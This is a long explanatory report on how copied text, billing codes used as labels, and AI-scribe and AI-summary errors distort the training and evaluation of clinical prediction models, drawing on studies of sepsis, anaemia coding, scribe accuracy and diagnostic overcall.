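The scores barely changed, and the same was true when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered factual questions from the charts of 276 liver transplant patients and 100 women who had given birth. Its average F1 score changed by less than 0.01 in each group.

This is good evidence that much of a chart's text is dispensable. It also gives reason to doubt that ordinary copying does much harm to current models, because removing text that had badly misled them should have raised their scores. The three prediction models read only the most recent 32,000 tokens of each record, so shortening the notes let them read further back in time, but even that hardly helped.

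Average scores can hide changes that matter for a particular use. The model for bleeding after birth caught fewer true cases with shortened notes, but it also raised fewer false alarms. Cahoon and colleagues also did not test whether models trained on shortened notes work better at other hospitals, where removing template shortcuts should help most.

The clearest benefit was lower cost. Stanford would save an estimated $1.00 million to $13.58 million over three years, depending on the model used, if staff asked a model one question at each visit and it read the whole chart every time. That estimate does not include the discounts that AI companies offer for text a model has already processed.

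TRACE works less well on datasets without records of copying. It removed only 12% of the text in MIMIC-III, which lacks these records, although MIMIC-III also has fewer notes per patient in which to find repeats.

AI scribes and summarizers could cause a similar problem, because they can restate an old fact in new words in each note. Steinkamp's ten-word test would count each version as new text, and TRACE would probably keep them all. If software had described the man's kidney injury differently in each of his ten notes, the shortened record could still mention it ten times.

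## Billing codes as labels for training and testing

Developers often use diagnosis codes as labels, the answers they train a model to give, so billing can change those labels as well as the notes the model reads. Current models seem to cope fairly well with clutter in notes, but training pushes a model to reproduce its labels, including the wrong ones.

### Why developers use codes

Billing codes already exist in the same format at every American hospital, because insurers will not pay without them. Doctors could instead label the data by reading charts, but at ten minutes a chart, 100,000 charts would take one doctor about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work.

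Very large projects have no practical alternative to using billing codes as labels. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained a family of models on the records of 118 million patients. They also built ordinary models for comparison, labelling up to 5 million patient histories per task with rules that relied largely on diagnosis codes.

Developers test models against billing codes for the same reasons. If the codes supply both the training labels and the test answers, a model that learns an error in the codes is scored as correct when it repeats the error.

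### What a coded diagnosis measures

A diagnosis code reflects testing, documentation and the incentive to bill, as well as the illness.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 women have low haemoglobin after giving birth. The hospital repeats the blood test for 90% of them, doctors write the diagnosis for 60% of those tested, and coders assign codes to 95% of the written diagnoses. About 103 women get a code. The hospital then installs software that prompts doctors to write the diagnosis, and they do so 95% of the time. About 162 women then get a code. The coded rate has risen by more than half, although the same number of women have low haemoglobin.

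Before AI scribes were in use, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) described the consequences for machine learning in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* They noted that health data differ from the data in other applications because hospitals measure both the outcome and its predictors imperfectly. A model trained on such data can reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer gave the example of a model that predicted stroke in emergency patients. Its strongest predictors included an earlier stroke and a history of heart disease, as a doctor would expect, but also accidental injury, an abnormal breast finding, colon cancer screening and sinusitis, which are much harder to explain as causes of stroke. The researchers suggested that these unexpected predictors mark people who go to the doctor often. A stroke enters the record only if the patient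 seeks care and a doctor diagnoses it, so frequent visitors look more prone to stroke than they are. The "moral hazard" in the paper's title is the economists' term for insured people using more care because someone else pays. A model that treated heavy use as a sign of high risk would direct still more care to the same people.

Software that searches for diagnoses that pay well could add a similar distortion at a later step. A small fall in haemoglobin is more likely to be coded when software searches for it, just as a minor stroke is more likely to be coded in a patient who sees doctors regularly.

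### Random errors lower a model's test score

Some wrong codes are random errors, as when a coder clicks on the line above the right one, a mistake equally likely for any patient. But billing errors are usually systematic, meaning they occur more often in some patients than in others, for reasons that may be visible in the record.

Random errors predictably affect the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it, counting a tie as half.

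Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved how this score changes when some labels are wrong:

observed AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − a − b) + (a + b)/2

Here a is the share of labelled positives that are really negative, and b is the share of labelled negatives that are really positive. The formula holds if a + b is less than 1 and the wrongly labelled patients otherwise resemble the group they really belong to. For instance, the model's inputs for a woman with a mistaken anaemia code must resemble those for other women without anaemia.

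Suppose only one in five coded women has anaemia (a = 0.8), no anaemic woman lacks a code (b = 0), and the model's true AUROC is 0.90. The test compares a random coded woman with a random uncoded one. In one-fifth of these pairs the coded woman is anaemic, and the model ranks her higher 90% of the time. In the other four-fifths neither woman is anaemic, so the model ranks the coded woman higher only half the time. The observed AUROC is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

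However, random errors do not change which model scores higher. A second model with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.56 on the same labels, so the better model's lead would shrink from 0.10 to 0.02, and developers would need a much larger test set to detect it. Menon and colleagues also showed that a model needs more examples to learn well when many of its labels are wrong.

Menon and colleagues found this resistance to random error in the AUROC and in the balanced error, which averages the error rate among people who have the condition with the rate among those who do not. They gave evidence that essentially no other common measures have it. They also showed that, in general, nobody can work out from the faulty labels alone how common the condition is.

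Billing codes miss real cases as well as adding false ones. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*, a study of hospital patients in 2019, compared codes with a review of patients' charts. Reviewers found sepsis in 4.1% of patients, while codes that named sepsis explicitly appeared for 1.0%. If every coded case was real, about 3% of uncoded patients had sepsis (b ≈ 0.03). Random omissions on that scale would lower a true AUROC of 0.90 only to 0.89. But a model trained to estimate risk from those codes would put the average patient's risk at 1.0% when it was really 4.1%. A hospital that used the model to plan beds or staff could underestimate its sepsis cases by three-quarters, even if the model ranked patients well.

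### Billing errors can raise the score

Coding software selects patients systematically. If it searches charts for a fall in haemoglobin, the women who receive doubtful codes all have that fall in their laboratory results. A model trained on the codes usually receives those results as inputs, so it can learn the software's rule.

A Blue Cross plan audited a hospital system that recorded 235 anaemia codes per 1,000 maternity admissions in 2024, and found that fewer than 20% of the audited codes were valid. If that result holds for all the anaemia codes, at most 47 of the 235 were valid. The table assumes that there were 47 valid cases and that no uncoded woman met the criteria. It compares two hypothetical models, one that reproduces the codes exactly and one that flags only the valid cases.

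| Model | Women flagged per 1,000 | Valid cases among them | AUROC against the codes | AUROC against the audit criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the codes | 235 | 47 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Flags only valid cases | 47 | 47 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

A developer who had only the codes would choose the first model, which has a perfect test score but is right in at most one case in five, over the second, which makes no mistakes but scores 0.60. The formula gives the same 0.60 for a true AUROC of 1.00 and a = 0.8. More data from the same hospitals would make the developer's choice look safer.

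The first model's score of 0.90 against the audit criteria also looks respectable. The model scores this high because it flags all 47 valid cases and only about 20% of the other women. Because valid cases are uncommon, that 20% still amounts to 188 false alarms.

A real model would not copy the codes so exactly, because doctors accept some prompts and reject others. The number of valid cases also depends on the auditors' unpublished criteria.

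Changes in coding over time also affect a model's calibration, which is how well its predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 women a 3% risk, about three of them have the condition. At the audited system, the coded share rose from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years, so a model that was well calibrated in 2022 would seem to under-predict about eightfold by 2024, though the patients may not have changed.

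The usual response is to recalibrate the model by adjusting its predictions until they match recent data. Here the recent data reflect a billing change, so the recalibrated model would give women an average risk of 23.5%. By the auditors' standard at most 4.7% of them had the condition, so the model would overestimate their risk at least fivefold.

Statistical theory offers only limited help. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) describes how to estimate the best score any model could reach on a task, even from faulty labels. The method assumes that errors follow a simple pattern, and the paper lists as a limitation that the method cannot handle errors that depend arbitrarily on the individual case. Correcting for such errors would require further assumptions about how they arise, and hospitals rarely publish how their coding tools search.

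Health systems run programmes that give extra support to patients with many chronic conditions. Mullainathan (2021) said in a talk on the research that one algorithm for choosing those patients had already reached more than a hundred million people. Its developers used spending as a stand-in for need, so it predicted how much each patient would cost. Obermeyer, Mullainathan and colleagues found in 2019 that it predicted cost accurately but that, at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, because the health system had spent less on Black patients' care. Checking the label for errors would not have revealed the problem, because it was an accurate record of spending.

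### Sepsis in claims and in clinical records

Researchers have compared codes with clinical evidence more thoroughly for sepsis than for anaemia. No single test identifies sepsis, so even the choice of codes is debatable. *Validity of administrative data in recording sepsis*, a systematic review, covers 38 definitions of sepsis built from more than 130 codes.

Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, counted sepsis cases at 409 hospitals from 2009 to 2014 using both the codes in claims and clinical data, such as signs that doctors suspected infection and that the patient's organs were failing. Sepsis increased by about 10% a year in the claims but was stable by the clinical criteria, with an estimated change of 0.6% a year. The Hospitalist reported that 5.9% of hospitalized adults met the clinical criteria in 2014 and that 15% of those patients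 died in hospital.

In PSQH's *Sepsis Study Pits EHR vs. Claims Data*, Rhee said that awareness, diagnosis and coding of sepsis were all increasing, but that the study cast doubt on whether the disease was becoming more common. Greater awareness could raise the coded rate even if payment had no effect, and the comparison does not separate the two causes. The hospitals were using these codes years before generative AI, so a label can come to match the illness less closely even without AI.

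Codes can also drift in the other direction. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* reports that the sepsis rate measured from clinical data rose by 2.8% a year between 2009 and 2018, while the rate based on explicit sepsis codes fell by 4.0% a year. Developers therefore cannot correct for drift by assuming that codes always overstate.

These trends would affect the test results of a model trained on early claims and tested on later ones. If a sepsis model had been trained on American claims from 2009 and tested on claims from 2014, its predictions would have looked too low even if it had tracked the illness perfectly. In Hong Kong, the same kind of test would have made an accurate model's predictions look too high.

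### The Epic Sepsis Model and its labels

Epic, the EHR vendor, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The history of its two versions shows how much the definition of sepsis chosen by developers and testers matters.

A University of Michigan team tested the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. ACDIS's *Roughly 10% discrepancy in software sepsis prediction model, JAMA says* reports that the model ranked patients correctly 63% of the time, compared with the 76% Epic claimed. The team defined sepsis by combining public health surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes, and counted a code only if the patient also had signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within a few hours of each other. One of the researchers said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate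 than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, a definition he called "imprecise and not the one that is clinically meaningful".

A separate evaluation that used diagnosis codes as the reference reported an AUROC of 0.83. The labels may not explain the whole gap between 0.63 and 0.83, because the two evaluations took place at different hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, later tested the same first version at four health systems against a single clinical definition. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so differences between hospitals can be about as large as the gap.

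Wong and colleagues list "nonclinical outcome labels" as one of several possible reasons for the first version's poor results. Another is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so a model can score well by detecting a suspicion the doctor already has.

Epic released a second version in 2022 and trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. Hospitals also retrain it on their own patients. In the four health systems, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. The older results therefore no longer apply to hospitals that have switched, although more than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

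The second version also allows a cleaner test of how much the label matters. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) ran it silently on 198,494 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis. The table's last column shows how many flagged encounters were real cases at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms.

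| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The patients and predictions were identical, yet the AUROC varied by 0.09 across definitions, and the broadest definition counted more than twice as many sepsis cases as the narrowest. The highest AUROC came from a definition the hospital had not used to train the model, and the model's flags were correct less often under that definition than under Sepsis-3. All three definitions rely on clinical data, so payment did not determine any of them. Changing the case definition can change a model's score substantially even when nobody has miscoded anything.

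Clinical definitions also have weaknesses. As Wong and colleagues applied it, Sepsis-3 includes only patients for whom doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so it misses untreated sepsis. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make the patient a recorded case, much as a coding prompt may lead a doctor to write the diagnosis it suggests. Wong and colleagues considered whether alerts had this effect and found that the rate of sepsis did not change after the new model replaced the old one.

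Billing codes can also mislead people about whether a model helps patients. Dutta and colleagues describe one hospital's before-and-after study, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after staff began using alerts based on the Epic model. The study identified sepsis patients by their billing codes, and Dutta and colleagues warn that greater awareness of sepsis may have added milder cases. For example, if 20 of 100 coded patients die, the death rate is 20%. If the hospital then codes another 50 patients with mild illness and one of them dies, the rate falls to 14%, even though the alerts have saved nobody.

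### Models trained on coded events

Newer models use codes more extensively than a sepsis predictor does, both as input and as the events they learn to predict. Waxler and colleagues trained one such model, Comet, on Cosmos, a collection of de-identified records that health systems using Epic have pooled. Comet turns each patient's history into a sequence of events such as diagnoses, test results, medication orders and billed procedures, and learns to predict the next event much as a language model learns to predict the next word. It does not use clinical notes.

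To estimate a patient's risk, Comet generates many possible futures and counts how often an event appears in them. If 6 of 60 simulated futures include a heart failure code, the estimated risk is 10%. Strictly speaking, this is the chance that the code will appear in the record.

The records run from January 2012 to April 2025, so they include the years when AI scribes began to spread. Comet receives diagnoses as ICD-10-CM codes. The billed procedures include level-of-service codes, so Comet can learn to predict the visit level that a scribe may help raise.

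Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks, and it generally matched or outperformed models built for a single task. In predicting readmission within 30 days, its largest version had an AUROC of 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best specialized model. Each diagnosis also appeared in its simulated futures at close to the same rate as in the same patients' records over the following year. These results are strong evidence that Comet can forecast records. If a billing tool had increased the number of anaemia codes in those records, an accurate forecast would include the increase.

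Imprecise diagnoses probably affected one set of Comet's predictions. Waxler and colleagues tested whether Comet could tell nine joint and rheumatic diseases apart in the year before patients received a diagnosis. It flagged most patients for osteoarthritis at some point, whatever disease they turned out to have. The researchers thought this was partly because osteoarthritis is common and partly because early diagnosis and documentation are often inaccurate or imprecise.

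Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that documentation errors affect the training data and that definitions based on codes do not always match what happened to the patient. They do not list payment incentives or changes in coding practice among the limitations, and their test design could not have revealed such changes. They randomly assigned 90% of patients to training and 10% to testing, so both groups came from the same years and hospitals. If a model had learned a coding trend, the test data would contain the same trend. Training on records up to 2022 and testing on records from 2024 would be more informative, and the researchers describe tests that split the data by time as an important step for future work.

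Comet's vocabulary includes the type of visit and the department but no marker for the hospital. If one hospital's software prompts for anaemia and another's does not, Comet can account for the difference only through indirect clues, such as the patient's earlier codes. Without such clues, it will learn an average that may fit neither hospital.

Epic now calls the models Curiosity. Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity* (2026) describes possible uses ranging from managing chronic disease and suggesting diagnoses to running hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic unveils AI model for clinical foresight* lists decisions such as whether to admit a patient with abdominal pain or whether an early discharge is safe. A forecast of the record may be what a hospital needs to plan for how many visits to expect, but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know about the illness.

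### When codes still rank patients usefully

Developers can reasonably argue that a label does not have to be right for every patient, as long as people who are more likely to be ill are also more likely to have the code. Many uses of a model only require it to rank patients by risk. A clinic with time to phone 50 patients wants the 50 at highest risk, and it may not matter whether the model puts their risk at 10% or 30%.

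The formula for random errors supports this reply, because such errors leave the best ranking unchanged. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the result to some errors that vary from patient to patient. Its proof requires that the chances of the two kinds of error add up to less than 1 for every patient, and that the errors vary only with how likely the patient is to have the disease. For example, errors may be more common in borderline cases. Under these assumptions, a patient with a higher chance of having the disease always has a higher chance of receiving the code.

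Some billing effects may nearly meet the conditions. Suppose a hospital's software prompts doctors whenever haemoglobin falls, and doctors accept the prompt more often after larger falls. Women who lost more blood would then be more likely to have the code, and a model trained on that hospital's records would rank the hospital's patients sensibly, though the model's predicted risks could still be several times too high.

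The ranking becomes unreliable when the chance of a code depends on something other than the illness. Suppose one hospital codes every anaemic woman and, because of its software, 20% of women without anaemia. A second hospital, without such software, codes only 15% of its anaemic women and none of the others. A model trained on both, with some information about which hospital each woman attended, would rank a woman without anaemia at the first hospital above an anaemic woman at the second. Age could cause the same problem. Hospitals code stays more intensively once Medicare is paying, so the ranking of a 64-year-old and a 66-year-old would partly reflect who insures them.

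Even within one hospital, a model trained on billing codes may not be able to rank the patients a clinic must choose among. The imaginary model that reproduced the audited system's codes separated the 235 coded women from everyone else but could not rank them. If staff phoned 50 of the 235 at random, they would reach about 10 of the 47 women with valid diagnoses. A model trained on haemoglobin values might do better, because it could put the lowest readings first.

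The reply is therefore strongest for a model that ranks patients at a single hospital with stable coding practices, for a purpose that doesn't need exact probabilities. It also works better for outcomes that depend little on how doctors word a diagnosis, such as death or readmission, which makes Comet's readmission result more convincing than its disease predictions. The reply is weakest for a model trained on records from many hospitals while only some of them are installing coding software, as is increasingly the case for records from 2023 onwards.

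## When AI-written notes are taken as ground truth

Developers who distrust billing codes might turn to the notes, because a clinician has read and signed them. If an AI scribe wrote the first draft, the value of that signature depends on how well the clinician checked the text. But once the note is signed, other doctors, insurers, courts and researchers treat it as the account of what happened.

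In *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden*, Morse, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) explicitly treated the notes that clinicians submitted to the EHR as ground truth, because clinicians were required to review and edit every AI draft. The researchers work for Included Health, a telehealth company that built its own scribe, and they compared the scribe's drafts with the submitted notes. For the section on the patient's current illness, the drafts had an average BERTScore of 0.97. BERTScore uses a language model to measure how close two texts are in meaning, and identical texts score 1.00. The drafts were only 4% longer than the submitted notes. Morse and colleagues concluded that clinicians mostly tightened the wording without changing the meaning.

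Unread drafts would also score highly. If a clinician signs a draft without changing it, the final note is identical to the draft and scores 1.00, whatever mistakes it contains. The company does not keep transcripts of visits, so nobody could find out later which drafts were accurate and which were unread.

### What a signature would have to guarantee

A signed note can serve as ground truth only if the clinician read all of it and remembered the visit well enough to notice what was wrong or missing. The clinician must also have corrected it to match what happened, rather than what an insurer or a lawyer would want to see.

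In law, signing a note mainly establishes who is responsible for it. *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the physician who signs an AI-drafted note is liable in nearly every scenario, and that vendors' contracts usually limit the vendors' liability. Physicians therefore have a reason to check the notes, but a signature is not evidence that they did. At UCSF, where about 70% of physicians use a scribe, no technical mechanism confirms that a physician has read a note before signing it. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine there, doubted that he would be fully attentive to a fiftieth note after 49 perfect ones.

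People tend to check a machine less carefully when it is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias. According to a 2026 commentary in Medical Economics, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warned in 2025 that clinicians are susceptible to this bias when they accept scribe output. If a scribe improves from ten errors in 100 notes to two, doctors may therefore check its notes less closely and leave more errors in the record than expected.

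### Fabrication, omission and distortion

Scribes make three kinds of error that matter to anyone who reuses the notes.

- Fabrication: the note states something that has no basis in the visit. One draft at the University of California, Davis, gave a patient a history of osteoporosis without supporting evidence.
- Omission: the note leaves out something that belongs in it. Another draft at Davis left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication.
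- Distortion: the note changes the meaning of something that people did say. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report from a cardiology clinic, describes a patient who talked about past cancer treatment and a draft that then read "Advice: continue chemotherapy".

The Davis examples come from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). In a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians assessed 356 of their own AI drafts, usually within a few hours of the visit. They found omissions in 18.0% of drafts and fabrications in 11.5%. Another 9.3% contained real information from the conversation that was inaccurate, misplaced or attributed to the wrong person, a category close to distortion. In 5.3% of drafts, physicians rated an error as a serious risk if left uncorrected. About two-thirds of drafts had no fault that affected the quality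 score.

Other published rates look much lower. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) puts the overall error rate of modern scribes at about 1–3% and warns that studies define errors differently. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites research in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 sentences and found about 1.5% fabricated and 3.5% omitted. Much of the gap comes from counting sentences instead of notes. If each sentence independently has a 1.5% chance of being fabricated, a 20-sentence note has a 26% chance of containing at least one fabrication, so the Davis figure of 11.5% of notes is not surprisingly high.

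Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch in review, because the reviewer has to notice something that is missing. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found omissions in all six.

Notes that clinicians write unaided are not ground truth either. Topaz and colleagues cite earlier work in home care, where nurses never documented about half of the patient problems they had discussed aloud. It is therefore more useful to compare AI notes with clinicians' notes than to treat either as a perfect record. A Veterans Health Administration study compared the two using recordings of standardized visits, with 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. The AI notes scored lower in all ten areas, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*, with the largest gaps in thoroughness,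 organization and usefulness. The study tested raw drafts, so it shows how much work reviewers have to do but not how good the signed notes are.

### How much clinicians change

The typical clinician changes little in an AI-written note. In the vendor's data on 960 notes at Davis, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words changed.

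If physicians had left drafts untouched regardless of quality, about 5% of all notes (about a third of 14.9%) would have entered the record with an uncorrected fault. The real share of untouched, faulty notes is probably smaller, since doctors are more likely to leave a good draft alone. But an edited note can also keep an error, and Taylor and colleagues did not check the signed notes. The study therefore doesn't report the error rate after review, which matters most to a developer.

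British general practitioners report similar variation in how often they correct notes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 users, 41% corrected nearly all of their generated notes and 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. Yet 44% found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. A researcher who pooled these doctors' notes could not tell which ones the doctors had carefully corrected and which they had barely looked at.

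Evidence is mixed on whether clinicians edit AI-written notes less the longer they use the tools. Some physicians keep more of the AI's text as they gain experience over their first year. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) found no such change at a Swedish health-care provider. Clinicians there spent a median of 84.0 seconds editing a note in their first two months and 84.5 seconds later. The share of notes with no recorded edits was also stable, at 42.4% and then 41.2%.

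This is more reassuring about whether effort fades than about how much effort clinicians make. Across the dataset, 138,196 of 376,596 notes (37%) had no recorded edits. Clinicians may have accepted those notes as written, corrected them later in the EHR or discarded them, and Sanmark and colleagues could not tell which. The timer also ran only from the first edit to the last, so it could not measure reading time. Some of the researchers had ties to the vendor, although an independent analyst ran the statistics.

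More editing would not necessarily produce better notes. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested g-AMIE, a research system that interviews patients and drafts notes for a supervising doctor. The supervisors saw a clinically significant reason to edit the note in 40% of cases. Independent evaluators compared the edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, including the suitability of the diagnoses and treatment plans.

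### Why clinicians edit

Clinicians do correct facts in AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits in 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Tests and procedures featured in 40.0% of edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Only 4.1% changed how certain a statement sounded.

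In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 30 clinicians why they edited AI-drafted notes. Accuracy was a major reason. One draft said the patient had received a transplant that the patient's spouse had received. But 25 of the 30 also described editing for coding, legal or evidentiary reasons. One explained that more detail in the note allows more coding to justify the visit level. Another documented severity of illness so that the hospital's expected death rate would look appropriate.

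These additions may well be true, but they mean that review does not filter out the influence of billing. The software may add a diagnosis because it increases payment, and the clinician who checks the draft may have the same reason to keep it.

Later auditors often cannot check a note against the conversation it describes, because some tools keep no recording or transcript. The signed note is then the only account apart from people's memories. Patients have good reasons to want recordings deleted, and the Swedish system protects privacy by processing audio as it arrives and storing none of it. GAO also warned in July 2026 that few independent studies have evaluated the tools' accuracy.

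*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied 30,000 visits documented with Abridge's scribe and estimated that more than 45% of the notes clinicians had edited contained at least one addition or other change that the model's input did not support. Many of these edits are probably correct, because doctors know about laboratory results and conversations that were not recorded. An auditor comparing a note with even a complete recording of the visit could not tell these correct additions from invented ones.

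### "Local recurrence unlikely"

Some errors survive review because almost every word in the summary is true. In the November 2026 experiment on AI summaries in patients' charts, Liu and colleagues give the example of a patient who has had cancer and repeatedly asks whether it has come back. The doctor does not think it has, and writes "local recurrence unlikely" to let other clinicians know. An AI model that condenses the note may treat recurrence as a diagnosis the doctor is actively considering. Liu and colleagues call this diagnostic overcall.

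The patient did raise recurrence, and the doctor did judge how likely it was, but the note presents a worry the doctor had answered as an open question. A busy reviewer who sees "possible local recurrence" will recognize the topic and may well move on.

Doctors' usual phrasing makes this mistake more likely. One of the Irvine clinicians described writing "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" for legal protection in case the disease appeared later. The chart then names a disease that the doctor thinks the patient doesn't have.

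Drafts can also sound too certain. Irvine clinicians complained that the scribe turned "possibly" into a definite statement and recorded a diagnosis as confirmed when the doctor had only ordered tests for it. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 draft sections with the final versions. In passages that clinicians rewrote, they added words of uncertainty to 4,803 sections that had none and removed them entirely from 3,135. The word list is crude, since it counts "or" and "if" as signs of doubt, but the direction of the changes fits the complaints. About 90% of sections had no such change, either because the draft was right or because nobody noticed the error.

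Whether a hospital note calls a diagnosis "unlikely" or "possible" can affect the bill. For inpatient stays, but not clinic visits, the official US coding guidelines require coders to report a diagnosis that the doctor still calls "possible" or "suspected" at discharge as if the patient had it. An overstated diagnosis that reaches the discharge summary could therefore become a diagnosis code, and later a training label, even if no one ever believed the patient had the condition.

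### What AI summaries did to later summaries

Liu and colleagues tested how AI-written text in a chart affects the next model that reads it. They took 300 hospital admissions, each from a different patient, from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records. A "reader" model received all the notes from before discharge and wrote the hospital-course section of the discharge summary. The researchers compared it with the one the patient's clinician had written.

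The researchers also gave the reader altered versions of each chart. In one version, they inserted another model's summaries of the earlier notes between the original notes. In the comparison versions, they inserted the same amount of text in the same places, but copied it from earlier human notes or used standard template wording. The inserted text made up 5% to 50% of the final chart.

One measure was ROUGE-L, which scores two texts from 0 to 100 by the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. When inserted text made up 25% of the chart, AI summaries lowered ROUGE-L by 0.66 to 1.13 points compared with copied human text. All seven reader models showed the drop. One of them read summaries it had written itself, and its score fell about as much as the main reader's.

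To test whether the wording of the AI text caused this, the researchers had the model rewrite the copied human notes in its own words while keeping their content. The reworded notes changed ROUGE-L by at most 0.07 points, and the differences were not statistically significant. The AI summaries still did worse than the reworded notes, by 0.59 points at the 25% share. The cause was therefore the content of the summaries, not their wording.

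The loss is small, about half as large as the normal variation between two runs of the same model. Part of it may not reflect lower accuracy. With AI summaries in the chart, the main reader wrote longer summaries with about four more claims each, many of which the clinician's version did not mention. The share of claims that contradicted the clinician barely changed. An AI judge rated accuracy about the same when AI text made up 25% of the chart, and its ratings fell clearly, by 0.37 points on a five-point scale, only when AI text filled half the chart. The summaries seem to have become wordier and less like a doctor's, and somewhat less accurate in heavily altered charts.

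### Unsupported diagnoses that reappeared

The other half of the experiment tested for overcall. For each patient, the researchers chose a diagnosis that did not appear in the chart. A model reworded one passage of a note to make the control chart, then added the diagnosis to that passage as an unconfirmed possibility to make the altered chart. The two charts were otherwise identical. Liu and colleagues counted a diagnosis as carried forward if it appeared in the summary of the altered chart but not in that of the control.

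| Reader model and source of the added diagnosis | Related to the main illness | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | 24.6% | 16.1% |
| Main reader, diagnoses added by a different model | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Five other readers | 5.8% to 31.2% | 2.5% to 23.9% |

The gap between related and unrelated diagnoses was not statistically significant. The model that produced lower rates had added shorter phrases, and phrases of similar length from the two models reappeared about equally often. This suggests that a diagnosis is more likely to spread when its description in the note is longer, although the subgroups were small.

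At most 0.6% of summaries stated a possible diagnosis as confirmed. The researchers had told the readers to preserve any uncertainty in the notes, so a reader that repeated "possible heart failure" was following its instructions. The two readers rated most accurate on the original charts also repeated the most added diagnoses, possibly because a more careful reader reproduces more of the record, including its errors.

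Overall quality scores did not reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues compared quality between altered and control charts 70 times across all the models and found only two statistically detectable differences, both tiny. A hospital that monitored its summarizer with these scores would have seen nothing unusual, even though 31.2% of the added diagnoses related to the main illness reached the summaries with one reader model.

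A clinician on the research team then reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered chart. The clinician agreed with the AI evaluator on 22 pairs about whether the diagnosis had spread, but judged only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses to be overcalls and found most of the others reasonable given the chart. The 24.6% and 16.1% figures therefore include some diagnoses that a doctor might have considered anyway. Seven of the 14 overcalls reappeared, and the clinician thought five of those seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change treatment. The researchers chose equal numbers of pairs in which the evaluator did and did not find spread, so seven of 14 is not an estimate of how often overcalls spread.

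Several features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to hospitals in 2026. The researchers inserted the AI text themselves, and most of the added diagnoses repeated the formal title of a billing code word for word, which clinicians seldom do. The charts date from before generative AI, and the models that read them were open-weight, not the strongest commercial ones. The researchers altered each chart only once, so they did not test whether errors build up as AI summaries accumulate.

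The test also had no billing incentive, since Liu and colleagues picked diagnoses by how often they occur with the patient's main illness. A coding tool would search for diagnoses that pay and would usually find some support in the chart, such as a fall in haemoglobin. Such diagnoses might spread more easily because they look plausible, or do less harm because more of them are true. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

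### Scoring a new model against an old one's notes

Liu and colleagues could measure these effects because clinicians had written the reference summaries years before AI tools existed. A developer who repeats the test on recent charts may have to use references drafted by an AI scribe or summarizer. If an overcall appeared in both the chart and the signed summary, a model would score higher for repeating it than for leaving it out.

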